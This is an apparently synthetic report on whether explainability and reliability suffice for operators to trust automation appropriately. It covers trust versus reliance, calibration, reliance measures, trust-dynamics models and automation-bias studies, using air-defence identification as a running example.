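# Are explainability and reliability enough for operators to trust automation appropriately?

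## Trust, reliance and what "enough" would mean

Trust in automation is a subject within human factors, the study of how people work with machines. It concerns whether operators act on a machine's output or on their own judgement, a decision they make all the time, often without noticing. For example, when software labels a radar track as a hostile aircraft, an air-defence operator has a few seconds to accept or reject the label. The operator could kill a friendly crew by accepting a wrong label, or let an attack through by rejecting a correct one.

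Designers often try to help by raising the machine's reliability, which is how often it performs correctly under stated conditions. They also try to make it easier to understand, through transparency (how far the system shows its current state, plans, reasoning, expected results and uncertainty) or explainability (its capacity to give reasons for a particular output in a form its user can understand). If they succeed at both, will operators trust the system as much as they should and no more, or does that also depend on who the operator is, how person and machine work together, and what the organisation around them is like?

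Part of the difficulty is that "trust" in everyday speech can mean a person's opinion or action, or a quality of the machine, and any of these can be present without the others.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The usual definition, from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), is that trust is a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will further their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Because trust is an attitude, we can't observe it directly in what an operator does. The definition also requires vulnerability, so someone with nothing at stake in the label neither trusts nor distrusts it.

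Trustworthiness is the machine's actual ability to serve the operator's goals. Reliance is the operator's behaviour: following the system's advice or leaving a task to it. Lee and See connect attitude to behaviour using a chain from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. In their account, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to action as far as circumstances permit, but something can interfere at every step.

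Trustworthiness, trust and reliance can therefore each change without the others. If an enemy starts flying an aircraft type that is new to the software, trustworthiness falls, but an operator who has not heard about it trusts and relies on the software as before. A colleague's story about a bad identification may lower the operator's trust without changing reliance, because forty tracks are on the screen and there is no time to check any of them. On a quiet night, the same operator may check every label by hand without having changed their opinion of the software. Lack of time can also prevent reliance, as in Lee and See's example of operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, conclude that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance once time pressure,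 perceived risk and self-confidence are taken into account.

Early experiments suggested that trust and reliance are loosely connected, since information about a machine sometimes changed both and sometimes changed only trust. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system brought users' confidence closer to its real reliability but hardly changed their willingness to take its advice. In a 2008 study of a combat identification aid, by contrast, people who knew the aid's reliability trusted it and relied on it more than people who did not.

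### Misuse and disuse

The standard names for the two ways of getting reliance wrong come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). "Misuse" is overreliance on automation, which leads people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions, and "disuse" is neglecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose navigation system malfunctioned and whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers. False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who ignore how rare the target is. If one track in a thousand is hostile and a detector wrongly flags one friendly track in a hundred, the operator will see about ten false alarms for every correct alarm. Parasuraman and Riley also used "abuse"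 to describe designers and managers automating functions without considering the effect on human performance and leaving the operator whatever remains.

For single decisions, overreliance means following a system when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Automation bias, the tendency to give automated advice more weight than it deserves, underlies overreliance. It leads people to act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or miss something the system did not flag (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion, which underlies underreliance, is the rejection of algorithmic advice in favour of one's own or another person's judgement even when the algorithm does better. *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You* (Cancro, Pan and Foulds, 2022) treats the two as opposite failures in one decision. For automation bias, it cites the Patriot missile battery that shot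 down a Royal Air Force jet after its operators trusted the system's recommendation. For algorithm aversion, it cites an estimate that American judges would have cut pre-trial detention by 41.9 per cent, with no rise in crime, had they agreed with an algorithm's predictions about who would fail to appear in court.

Operators misuse and disuse automation for different reasons, which affects what better machines can fix. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) distinguishes operators who do not notice that they can choose between automated and manual control, those who misjudge which would serve them better, and those who knowingly choose the worse option. A clearer display or a good explanation might well correct a misjudgement, but it seems much less likely to change the behaviour of someone who knows that the machine is better and overrides it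 anyway, perhaps out of pride in their skill or fear of blame.

### Calibration and discrimination

Lee and See describe the fit between trust and trustworthiness in terms of calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration is the match between how much an operator trusts a system and what the system can do. They call trust above the system's capability overtrust and trust below it distrust. Resolution is how finely trust varies with capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in what the system can do produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the system (functional specificity) or a particular moment (temporal specificity).

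An identification aid might be excellent with airliners, poor with small drones, and poor with everything during jamming. An operator whose overall trust matches the aid's overall record is calibrated. One with high functional specificity trusts it on airliners and doubts it on drones, and one with high temporal specificity grows wary when the jamming starts. The most specific trust applies to a single case, such as this label on this track now. The working term for success at that level is discrimination, which means following the system when it is right and not when it is wrong. In this report, appropriate trust must be calibrated overall and support discrimination between cases. Mehrotra and colleagues found no agreed definition of appropriate trust across the studies they reviewed.

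The two requirements are different, though easy to confuse because a well-calibrated operator sounds like one who will catch mistakes. Cancro and colleagues point out that knowing a system scored 99 per cent in testing does not help anyone decide whether the present case is the one in a hundred, or even whether it resembles the test cases.

A small calculation shows how large the gap can be. Suppose an aid identifies 90 of 100 aircraft correctly, the operator working alone would identify 80 correctly, and their mistakes are independent. Then both are right on 72 aircraft, only the aid is right on 18, only the operator is right on 8, and both are wrong on 2.

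An operator who always follows the aid labels 90 of the 100 aircraft correctly. A second operator has learned that the aid is 90 per cent reliable and tries to match that figure by accepting a random 90 per cent of its labels and judging the other ten aircraft unaided. This operator gets 89 right, 81 from the accepted labels and 8 from unaided judgement. A third operator, who follows the aid only when it is right and otherwise relies on unaided judgement, gets 98 right.

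The person can raise accuracy here from 90 to at most 98, and knowing the aid's reliability guarantees none of that gain. If anything, it discourages the operator from overriding the aid. When exactly one of the two is right, it is the aid in 18 of 26 cases, so an operator who knows both success rates but nothing else about the case does best to defer every time. That operator knows the aid's exact reliability and acts sensibly on it, but still accepts all ten of its errors.

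The result depends on the errors being independent. If the operator would also have misidentified all ten of the aircraft that the aid gets wrong, perfect discrimination would still yield only 90. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) quotes the researchers Chiou and Lee to the effect that calibrating trust makes no difference when the performance of person and automation is highly correlated. Discrimination also depends on the kind of error. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) separates systematic errors, which have a pattern that a person might learn to recognise, from random errors, which have none. If all the errors are random, the best policy is to follow whichever party is better on average.

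Greater reliability raises the 90. To move from 90 towards 98, the operator needs a way to tell bad labels from good ones while looking at them. The case for explanations is that they might provide one.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

To find out whether people discriminate, researchers need more than a count of how often they follow advice. Schoeffer and colleagues show why with a system that is right on seven decisions out of ten and a person who accepts seven of its recommendations. Depending on which seven, the person ends up with 100, 80, 60 or 40 per cent correct. Someone who cannot tell good recommendations from bad should expect 58. (In their set-up there are only two possible answers and rejecting one means taking the other, so the figures do not line up with the aircraft example, where the operator falls back on a separate judgement.)

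Schemmer and colleagues built their measures on a procedure with three steps. The person answers alone, sees the advice, and answers again. Two ratios follow:

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = wrong first answers that the person changed to match correct advice ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = correct first answers that the person kept against wrong advice ÷ all cases with a correct first answer and wrong advice

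Both measures range from 0 to 1. They exclude every case in which the person's first answer matches the advice, because it is impossible to tell whether the person relied on the machine or on themselves. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) applies the same exclusion. An older convention counts any acceptance of wrong advice as overreliance. It would include the two aircraft that the operator and the aid both misjudge, even though the aid did not cause the operator's errors.

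In the aircraft example, the first ratio is based on the 18 cases that only the aid gets right, and the second on the 8 that only the operator gets right.

| What the operator does | Correct out of 100 | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never follows the aid | 80 | 0 | 1 |
| Always follows the aid | 90 | 1 | 0 |
| Follows a random 90 per cent | 89 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Follows only when the aid is right | 98 | 1 | 1 |

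In the first three rows the two ratios add up to 1, as expected for an operator who cannot tell good advice from bad and can improve one score only by lowering the other by the same amount. Real interventions sometimes produce this kind of trade-off. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes an experiment in which explanations that included examples led people to accept more good advice (higher RAIR) than explanations that listed important features, but to resist less bad advice (lower RSR) than no explanation did. The examples seem to have persuaded people more than they helped them judge the advice.

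In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) use the same idea to divide up lost performance. They measure how often a person sides with the AI when the two disagree, then work out how well a perfectly rational decision-maker could have done while siding with it equally often. They call any shortfall from that score discrimination loss. In the aircraft example, the perfect discriminator sides with the aid on 18 of the 26 contested aircraft, or 69 per cent. An operator who sides with it equally often, but at random, gets about 87 right in total instead of 98.

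Guo and colleagues then reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made people rely too much on the AI. The reanalysis confirmed that people sided with the AI more often than was ideal, but this hurt their performance very little. Siding with it on the wrong questions hurt their performance more. The main estimate assumes an ideal decision-maker who knew every outcome in advance, which exaggerates how much anyone could have improved, but a more cautious estimate led to the same conclusions. If the finding holds more widely, training operators to trust a machine "less" or "more" would address the smaller part of the problem.

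RAIR and RSR are hard to use in practice because they require the operator to answer before seeing the advice. The air-defence operator sees the track and the label together, so never gives a first answer. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real settings are like this, and that asking for a first answer may anchor the second. The evidence also comes mostly from novices, who took part in 20 of the 22 experiments with objective measures of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*.

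### Why questionnaires and behaviour disagree

Asking people whether they trust a system is far easier than staging enough errors to see what they do, and many studies have only asked. The answers can be badly misleading. In one of the experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants received feedback on an unhelpful assistant, rated its reliability at 2.5 on a seven-point scale, and still followed its advice on 61 per cent of the final trials. Reliance may also change when reported trust does not. Schemmer and colleagues asked about 200 people to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI's help. Highlighting the words behind the AI's verdict raised RAIR from 30 to 39 per cent, a statistically borderline result, but average trust barely differed, at 4.45 without the highlighting and 4.40 with it.

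Trust and reliance can be positively correlated across a whole sample but negatively correlated within groups. In the fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* (2026), stated trust and agreement with the AI correlated at 0.425 across all participants, so trust accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in agreement. The correlation was negative in each of the three groups with separately reported figures, clearly so in two. The overall correlation is therefore a poor guide to what a particular operator with a particular display will do.

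Trust questionnaires and measures of reliance can disagree for several reasons. A questionnaire collects one opinion about the system as a whole, while reliance consists of many separate decisions, so a person can think well of an adviser and still reject today's advice. Reliance also responds to pressures unrelated to opinion. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained in interviews that AI made things up and reasoned shallowly, yet they relied on it more than on the human experts they rated higher. The researchers attribute this to social factors that made the AI easier to turn to. People with a low opinion of a system may also rely on it because they have even less confidence in their own ability at the task.

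*Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes a validated three-item trust questionnaire that responds to changes in a system's trustworthiness and predicts people's intention to rely on it. But a high score is desirable only if the aid is good. To judge whether reliability or explanation produces appropriate trust, researchers therefore have to give more weight to what people did when the advice was right and when it was wrong than to their questionnaire answers.

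### Three readings of "enough"

"Are reliability and explainability enough?" can be a very easy question or a hard one, depending on how much "enough" has to cover.

On the strictest reading, explainability and reliability are enough only if they produce appropriate trust in every operator and every setting. A single well-documented failure refutes that claim, and exhaustion will cause such failures in some operators. Few engineers would defend so strong a claim about anything, so refuting it achieves little.

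A more useful definition of "enough" is enough on average, for typical operators doing their usual work. Testing this requires evidence of how often trained people in realistic conditions accept bad advice or reject good advice, and whether both rates fall as machines become more explainable and reliable. Isolated disasters do not settle the question, and laboratory studies of novices do not settle it directly.

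The third reading assumes that operators have already had ordinary training. It is the fairest to designers, since no army puts untrained operators in charge of a missile battery. But if a reliable, well-explained system works only after training, part of the result comes from the operators and the organisation that trained them. The dispute is then over whether training is a routine final step or the source of most of the result.

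The National Academies' committee repeats Chiou and Lee's point that it may be right to rely on an AI that performs a task worse than a person would, because doing so frees the person for something more important. For example, an operator watching forty tracks may sensibly leave the routine ones to a mediocre aid. The appropriate level of reliance therefore depends on the rest of the operator's job and can't be determined from the aid's accuracy and explanations alone.

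The technical answer is that competent operators can trust a system appropriately if it is reliable enough and can show its reasoning, so any remaining errors of trust call for better engineering. The holistic answer is that appropriate trust depends jointly on the machine, the operator, how they work together and the organisation around them, so improving the machine alone will not ensure it.

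## How trust follows a system's reliability

Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, reviewed experiments that varied a system's reliability and found that operators generally trusted and used the system more when it was more reliable. But operators cannot see reliability directly, so they have to estimate it from their prior expectations and a limited number of successes and failures. Their estimate can stay wrong for a long time.

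### How an operator learns what a system can do

An air-defence operator who receives a new identification aid has no record of its performance, so early trust rests on what the operator learns about its purpose from the manual, instructors and other crews. Lee and See describe an experiment by Muir and Moray in which operators read a description of some automation before using it. Their trust depended first on faith in the automation's purpose and only later on its predictability. Trust between people often develops in the opposite order.

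The operator then sees some labels confirmed and others contradicted, and revises that first expectation. The revised trust changes how often the operator accepts a label, which affects what the operator sees next. Lee and See call this a closed loop. Its effect depends on the kind of automation. If a system highlights possible targets, an operator who distrusts it can still learn about it by watching what it highlights without acting on it. If a controller runs a pump, an operator who switches to manual can no longer watch the controller work, and may never find out if engineers repair it. Operators check automation less often when they trust it, so their trust may keep growing despite occasional faults.

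The loop can also magnify small differences between people. Suppose two operators have almost the same opinion of a new controller, but only one thinks well enough of it to switch it on. That operator sees it work and trusts it more, while the other gains no experience of it and may come to trust it even less. Lee and See suggest that this is one reason people differ so much in how far they trust the same machine.

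Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2022) write in *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* that people tend to assume at first that automation is perfect, then quickly lose trust in it after any error. They are less forgiving of a machine than of a person. Hobbs and colleagues cite a pilot, interviewed for a study of cockpit automation, who thought a single mistake would probably lead pilots to turn the system off and lose its protection.

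### The pasteurisation plant experiments

The best-known experiments on this loop used a simulated pasteurisation plant with three automatic controllers. Operators could leave the work to the controllers or do it by hand. Lee (1992) reports four of these experiments in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*. Lee introduced faults, some transient and some continuous, and tracked operators' trust in the controllers, their confidence in controlling the plant themselves, and whether they used automatic or manual control.

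In the first experiment, a fault affected trust over several trials. Lee and See describe a roughly exponential pattern, in which the effect is largest immediately and then shrinks. For example, if each good trial restored a third of the remaining loss, a drop of 0.30 would shrink to 0.20, then 0.13, then 0.09. Trust fell and then recovered after a transient fault, but when a fault persisted, trust kept falling until operators understood the fault and learned to work around it. Trust did not fully recover when reliability improved, perhaps because operators who had switched to manual control could no longer see how well the automation was working.

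A fault in one controller did not reduce operators' trust in similar but independent controllers. Appropriate trust requires this functional specificity. Trust also depended on how predictable a fault was, as well as how large. In related experiments by Muir and Moray, and by Moray and others, a small, erratic fault damaged trust more than a large, constant one. This makes sense because an operator can correct for a pump that always delivers 10% too little.

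Some of these details may not hold up. Patton's review lists only six participants for each correlation it takes from Muir and Moray's 1996 study, *Trust in automation. Part II*. FORRT's atlas of replications records a failed attempt in 2021 to reproduce that study with a simulated pasteuriser. Lee's experiments were separate from that study. The third repeated the second with different faults and reached the same result, although Lee ran both.

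### Trust compared with self-confidence

In the second experiment, Lee found that trust predicted operators' use of the automatic controllers when combined with their confidence in controlling the plant by hand. Operators tended to leave the automation on when they trusted it more than their own skill, and to take over when they trusted it less. A statistical model that tracked trust and self-confidence from trial to trial, and allowed for each operator's standing bias towards manual or automatic control, explained between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variation in use, which is more than trust alone would have explained.

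Operators may recognise that a machine has become more reliable and still not use it because they think they are better. In a study of a navigation aid described by Lee and See, errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, who were confident of finding their own way, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. Self-confidence can also be mistaken. In another experiment they cite, people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that was modelled on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well. Patton describes work by Riley in which self-confidence influenced the use of automation but did not accurately reflect competence, and people who did the task badly by hand were no more likely than others to use the automation.

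Patton's own experiments, one of which asked participants to detect hostile ships, again linked greater use of automation to trust that exceeded self-confidence. In earlier studies, trust alone predicted use poorly. Patton averaged the published correlations between people's stated trust and their use of automation or agreement with it, and got 0.15, which means trust accounted for about 2 per cent of the differences in use. Individual results ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, and three of the negative ones came from the 18 participants in Lee and Moray's 1992 study. In the published version of the review, *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) conclude that more trusting people do not necessarily depend on automation more.

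Lee's much higher figures are consistent with this because Lee followed the same operators over time and accounted for their self-confidence and habits, whereas the correlations compare different people on trust alone. Someone who rates the automation at 0.6 and their own skill at 0.4 may well use it more than a colleague who rates the automation at 0.8 and their own skill at 0.9.

A recent US Army experiment fits less well with the idea that reliance follows reliability. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, had 17 military aviators handle four simulated flight tasks at once, with automation available for each. The automation was 70 per cent reliable in two trials and 90 per cent reliable in the other two, but the aviators used it at similar rates in both conditions. Neither their general propensity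 to trust automation nor the trust they reported after each trial predicted how long they left it on. They were more willing to automate tracking and resource management than communications or system monitoring. Using the automation more was associated with better scores. With 17 people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, and each trial lasted only about five minutes, which may be too short to learn the difference between 70 and 90 per cent reliability. Operators of a real system have longer to learn how reliable it is, but they may also see far fewer confirmed errors per hour.

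### A model of trust with two counts

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, offer a simple mathematical account of how trust changes with experience. They represent an operator's trust as a beta distribution, a probability distribution over the numbers from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two quantities, α and β. Here α works as a running count of good experience and β as a running count of bad. Predicted trust is the mean of the distribution:

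Trust = α ÷ (α + β)

Each success adds a fixed weight to α, and each failure adds a different fixed weight to β. The starting values of α and β represent what the operator expected before seeing the system perform. Their ratio determines the operator's initial trust, and their sum determines how firmly the operator holds it.

Suppose an operator starts with α = 8 and β = 2, so that trust is 0.80, and weights a failure four times as heavily as a success. One failure raises β to 6, and trust falls to 8 ÷ 14, or 0.57. The operator then needs to see 16 successes in a row, which bring α to 24, before trust returns to 24 ÷ 30, or 0.80.

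Some of this imbalance would occur even if the operator weighted successes and failures equally. Starting from 8 and 2, a success would raise trust to 0.82 and a failure would lower it to 0.73, because a failure is more surprising to someone who mostly expects success. The heavier weight on failures makes the drop much larger and makes very high trust hard to regain. An operator who begins almost certain that the aid is perfect, with α = 9.8 and β = 0.2, drops from 0.98 to 0.70 after one failure and needs 196 straight successes to return to 0.98. This is one possible explanation for why operators who expect perfection lose trust so easily.

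Over a long period the starting values cease to matter, and trust settles at a level that depends on reliability and the two weights. A system that is right 95 per cent of the time has 19 successes for every failure. If the failure counts four times, the operator accumulates 19 units of good experience for every 4 of bad, and trust settles near 19 ÷ 23, or 0.83. In general, for reliability r, success weight w<sub>s</sub> and failure weight w<sub>f</sub>:

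Settled trust = r·w<sub>s</sub> ÷ (r·w<sub>s</sub> + (1 − r)·w<sub>f</sub>)

| Reliability | Failure counts the same as a success | Failure counts 2.5 times | Failure counts 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

On these assumptions, operators who learn only from experience undertrust a system that is 95 per cent reliable, however much experience they have. The gap between trust and reliability is much smaller for a system that is 99 per cent reliable.

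The fourfold weight is only an illustration. Guo and Yang use a ratio of 2.5 in their own example and estimate the weights separately for each person. They tested the model on 39 people who worked with four simulated drones that detected threats with 70, 80 or 90 per cent reliability. The participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. Failures generally carried more weight than successes, and the model's typical error was 0.072 on the 0-to-1 trust scale, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two earlier models. The model needed each person's first ten ratings and another rating every ten trials to reach that accuracy. With a rating only every 25 trials, the error rose to 0.085.

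The model did not fit everyone. Guo and Yang sorted participants into "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust followed the drones' performance and then stabilised, "oscillators", whose trust fluctuated, and "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low regardless of performance. Four of the 39 participants almost always reported very low trust. Better performance is unlikely to raise trust among disbelievers.

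Settling at 0.83 may not be a mistake. A trust rating of 0.83 does not necessarily mean the operator believes the system is right 83 per cent of the time, and an operator whose errors can kill people has good reason to give errors more weight than successes. But an operator can be very cautious about acting on a hostile label while still knowing that the aid is right 95 times in 100. If the caution distorts their estimate of how often the aid is right, they may reject a good aid in favour of their own worse judgement. Patton's review suggests that this happens. People use a system that is 80 per cent reliable more than one that is 60 per cent reliable, but they often underestimate how reliable the system is, and the person and machine together often do worse than the machine would alone.

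### How much of trust is about performance

Several meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have compared performance with other influences on trust. Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011) did this for trust in robots. The robot's performance and attributes contributed most to trust, the environment had a moderate effect, and there was little evidence that the human's characteristics mattered. Across all the factors examined, the average correlation with trust was 0.26, and the average effect in experiments was 0.71 standard deviations.

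Later work puts more weight on the person and the context. Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues (2021) pooled 65 articles on trust in AI and found that characteristics of the person, the AI and the context all significantly predicted trust. The predictors included reliability and anthropomorphism, or how human-like the system seems. Everett, Claessens and colleagues argue in a review that trust in AI concerns its morality as well as its performance, and varies from person to person.

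The change may partly reflect what researchers have chosen to study. A meta-analysis can't detect the effect of something that few experiments have varied, and there was little early evidence. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) had 30 studies for its comparisons between groups and 16 for its correlations. *Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context* (Yu, 2025) drew on 592 effect sizes from 120 studies. Hancock (2021), in *Trust in AI*, a presentation of the Kaplan findings, said that reliability "remains critical" but called the rigorous research on trust in AI "threadbare", with the effects of context and of human-AI teaming perhaps the least studied.

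A more basic limitation for the question of appropriate trust is that these averages show what raises trust, whether or not it should rise. A friendly voice might raise an operator's trust in an identification aid without making its labels more accurate, and this would still count as a positive effect. Hancock himself warns that the model could be used to increase trust "even in malevolent systems".

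### Telling operators how reliable the system is

Operators can be slow and biased in learning a system's reliability from experience, so the obvious remedy is to tell them the figure. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested this in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009). Their simulated aid worked like a device that queries a target's transponder. A reply identifies the target as a friend. Without one, the aid can only report "unknown", and the target might be an enemy, a civilian or a friendly soldier whose transponder has failed. Twenty-four participants decided whether to shoot while the aid's reliability varied, and the researchers told half of them how reliable it was at each level.

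Participants who were told the system's reliability adjusted their general readiness to shoot more appropriately than those who had to work it out for themselves. The researchers measured reliance through this shift in readiness, which is a matter of calibration. A soldier who knows that four out of five "unknown" targets are hostile has a reason to shoot more readily than if three out of five were, but cannot tell from an overall figure which ones are friendly.

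Operators may also accept a reliability figure without relying on the aid accordingly. In the same experiment, participants' beliefs about the aid's reliability correlated with their trust, and their trust correlated with their reliance, but their beliefs did not correlate with their reliance.

In Guo and Yang's model, disclosing the system's reliability would change the starting counts. An operator who takes the statement "95 per cent reliable" as seriously as 100 observations would begin with α = 95 and β = 5. The first failure, again with a weight of four, would then lower trust only from 0.95 to 0.91, compared with the fall from 0.80 to 0.57 without disclosure. But if the operator keeps weighting failures this heavily, trust still drifts down, to about 0.85 after another 200 labels at the stated reliability, and eventually towards 0.83. On this account, a briefing protects trust from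 the first few errors, but operators would also need reminders of the actual record to keep their trust calibrated.

Disclosure can be especially useful when it describes a particular weakness. Lee and See report that people will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault in advance, presumably because they can allow for it. However, false information can also change behaviour. In an experiment they describe, false alarms made people slower to respond, but a rumour that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted this effect. A manufacturer's optimistic figure could do the same.

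### Why one reliability figure can mislead

A reliability figure describes a system's performance under the conditions tested, and operators may face different ones. Imagine that testers try an identification aid on 1,000 tracks, of which 900 are airliners and 100 are small drones. It labels 98 per cent of the airliners and 68 per cent of the drones correctly, so its overall reliability is 95 per cent. In a conflict where half the tracks are drones, the same aid would be right only 83 per cent of the time. Operators who had learned to expect 95 per cent would then overtrust it, especially on drones, where it would make nearly all its mistakes.

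More specific figures reduce this problem. Cancro and colleagues describe systems that report how often they have been right on similar cases or for a particular group, instead of one overall score. An operator who knows the separate figures for airliners and drones can adjust when the mix of traffic changes. But someone has to decide which past cases count as similar, and there may be no record for an aircraft the enemy has just introduced.

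Designers cannot aim for a single level of reliability that will secure trust. Lee and See found some evidence that trust drops sharply once reliability falls below a certain point, but estimates of that point ranged from 60 to 90 per cent depending on the system and the setting. They conclude that trust also depends on the timing and consequences of failures and on the operator's expectations.

When a software update changes a system's reliability, past experience becomes a poor guide to it. Guo and Yang assume that reliability stays constant, and their model shows what can go wrong when it doesn't. Suppose an operator started at 8 and 2 and has since seen 1,000 labels, 95 per cent of them correct, so that trust has settled at 0.83. An update then reduces the aid's reliability to 80 per cent. After another 100 labels, 20 of them wrong, the operator's trust has fallen only to 0.79, because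 most of the labels the operator has seen came from the old software. A newcomer who starts at 8 and 2 and sees only the last 100 labels ends up at 0.52, close to the 0.50 at which trust in an 80 per cent system would settle.

Real operators may be quicker or slower than this. In the model, the final level of trust depends only on the total numbers of successes and failures, not on their order. However, Lee and See cite an experiment by Fox and Boehm-Davis in which people who began with an unreliable system still trusted it less and relied on it less after it improved. If an army fields an aid early and fixes it later, the first users may therefore still avoid the better version.

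The developers also need evidence, so they can't give a new reliability figure on the day of the update. If the new version gets 95 of its first 100 checked labels right, its true reliability could plausibly be anywhere from about 89 to 98 per cent, even if conditions stay the same. A unit that can check only a few labels a week would need months to narrow that range, and another update might arrive first.

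## Why people check reliable automation less

A record of a system's errors depends on someone checking its output, and people tend to check less as the output improves. Complacency means checking automation less than its failure rate and the stakes warrant. It is hard to identify because some reduction in checking is sensible.

### How checking declines

Suppose an air-defence operator needs ten seconds to check a label against the track's speed, altitude and route. If the aid mislabels one track in 100, the operator spends about 17 minutes checking for every error found. If it mislabels one in 500, that rises to about 83 minutes, and 499 of the 500 checks only confirm that the label was right. The operator also has radio calls to answer and other tracks to watch, where ten seconds of attention usually brings some visible benefit. Operators can stop checking without ever deciding to, because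 each time they skip a check on a busy night and nothing goes wrong, the next one is easier to skip.

When the aid eventually mislabels a friendly aircraft, the wrong label looks the same as the correct ones. An operator who is busy with other tasks doesn't see the altitude reading that contradicts it.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, provided the first experimental evidence that this harms performance. Forty people used a flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions. Participants were supposed to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. Its detection rate stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people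 with a constant rate were substantially worse at catching the missed malfunctions than people with a varying one. When monitoring was the only task, people caught these malfunctions very efficiently whether or not the rate varied, so they were evidently able to spot them but missed them when they had other work to do.

This experiment is weaker evidence about high reliability than it may seem, because some people in the constant condition had automation that was constantly poor. Later work has a similar problem. Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed 40 studies of people working with automation in *Automation bias and verification complexity*. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, quote their finding that people made more automation bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied, and infer that greater accuracy makes automation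 bias more likely. But the varying automation was also less accurate on average, and its periods of poor accuracy kept reminding people that it could fail. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the level of accuracy from the effect of its steadiness.

The distinction between accuracy and steadiness matters for choosing a remedy. If steadiness is most of the problem, occasional reminders of failure might keep operators alert without making the aid any worse. Otherwise, the distinction may not matter much to a military designer, since a good identification aid is both accurate and steady in routine use.

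### Missed failures and false alarms

The best-known study of these errors among professionals is *Automation bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998), in which airline pilots used to computerised cockpits flew simulated flights where the automation sometimes failed. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a Georgetown University study of military human-machine teams, reports the results for the 25 pilots. The pilots missed 55 per cent of the failures that the automation did not flag, such as a wrongly loaded altitude clearance or radio frequency. Every pilot shut down an engine in response to a false fire alert, although the engine's other readings were normal.

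The 100 per cent figure comes from a single kind of alert, for which obeying is the safer choice. An airliner can usually land safely with one engine shut down, but an engine fire that the crew ignores could destroy it. So a pilot who doubted the alert might reasonably have shut the engine down anyway. The 55 per cent figure is also limited, because pilots without automation might have missed some of the same problems.

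In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka tested that possibility with 80 undergraduates. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button when they passed points on a map, and responded when gauges entered a red zone. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The aid handled 88 of 100 events correctly, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong instruction on six. Skitka told the aided group that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

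| Type of event | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

(The "about 6" follows from the other figures. For the six unannounced events, Skitka counted any response as correct, because it showed that the person had noticed.)

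The aid added about five correct responses overall, but the people who had it did much worse on the 12 events where it failed. On average, they missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for people working alone. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though they could have caught every one by checking the gauges or map. Only one person followed none of them, and 23 per cent followed all six.

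The aid announced 94 per cent of events, but these students estimated 81 per cent on average, and they underestimated the accuracy of its instructions by a similar amount. Although they undertrusted the aid as a whole, they still overrelied on it when it was wrong. Lowering an operator's opinion of a system therefore does not guarantee that the operator will catch its errors.

Medical software produces similar benefits and harms. In the experiment reported in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing errors, but participants also acted on incorrect alerts and missed errors that the software had not flagged.

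### Experts and people with only one task

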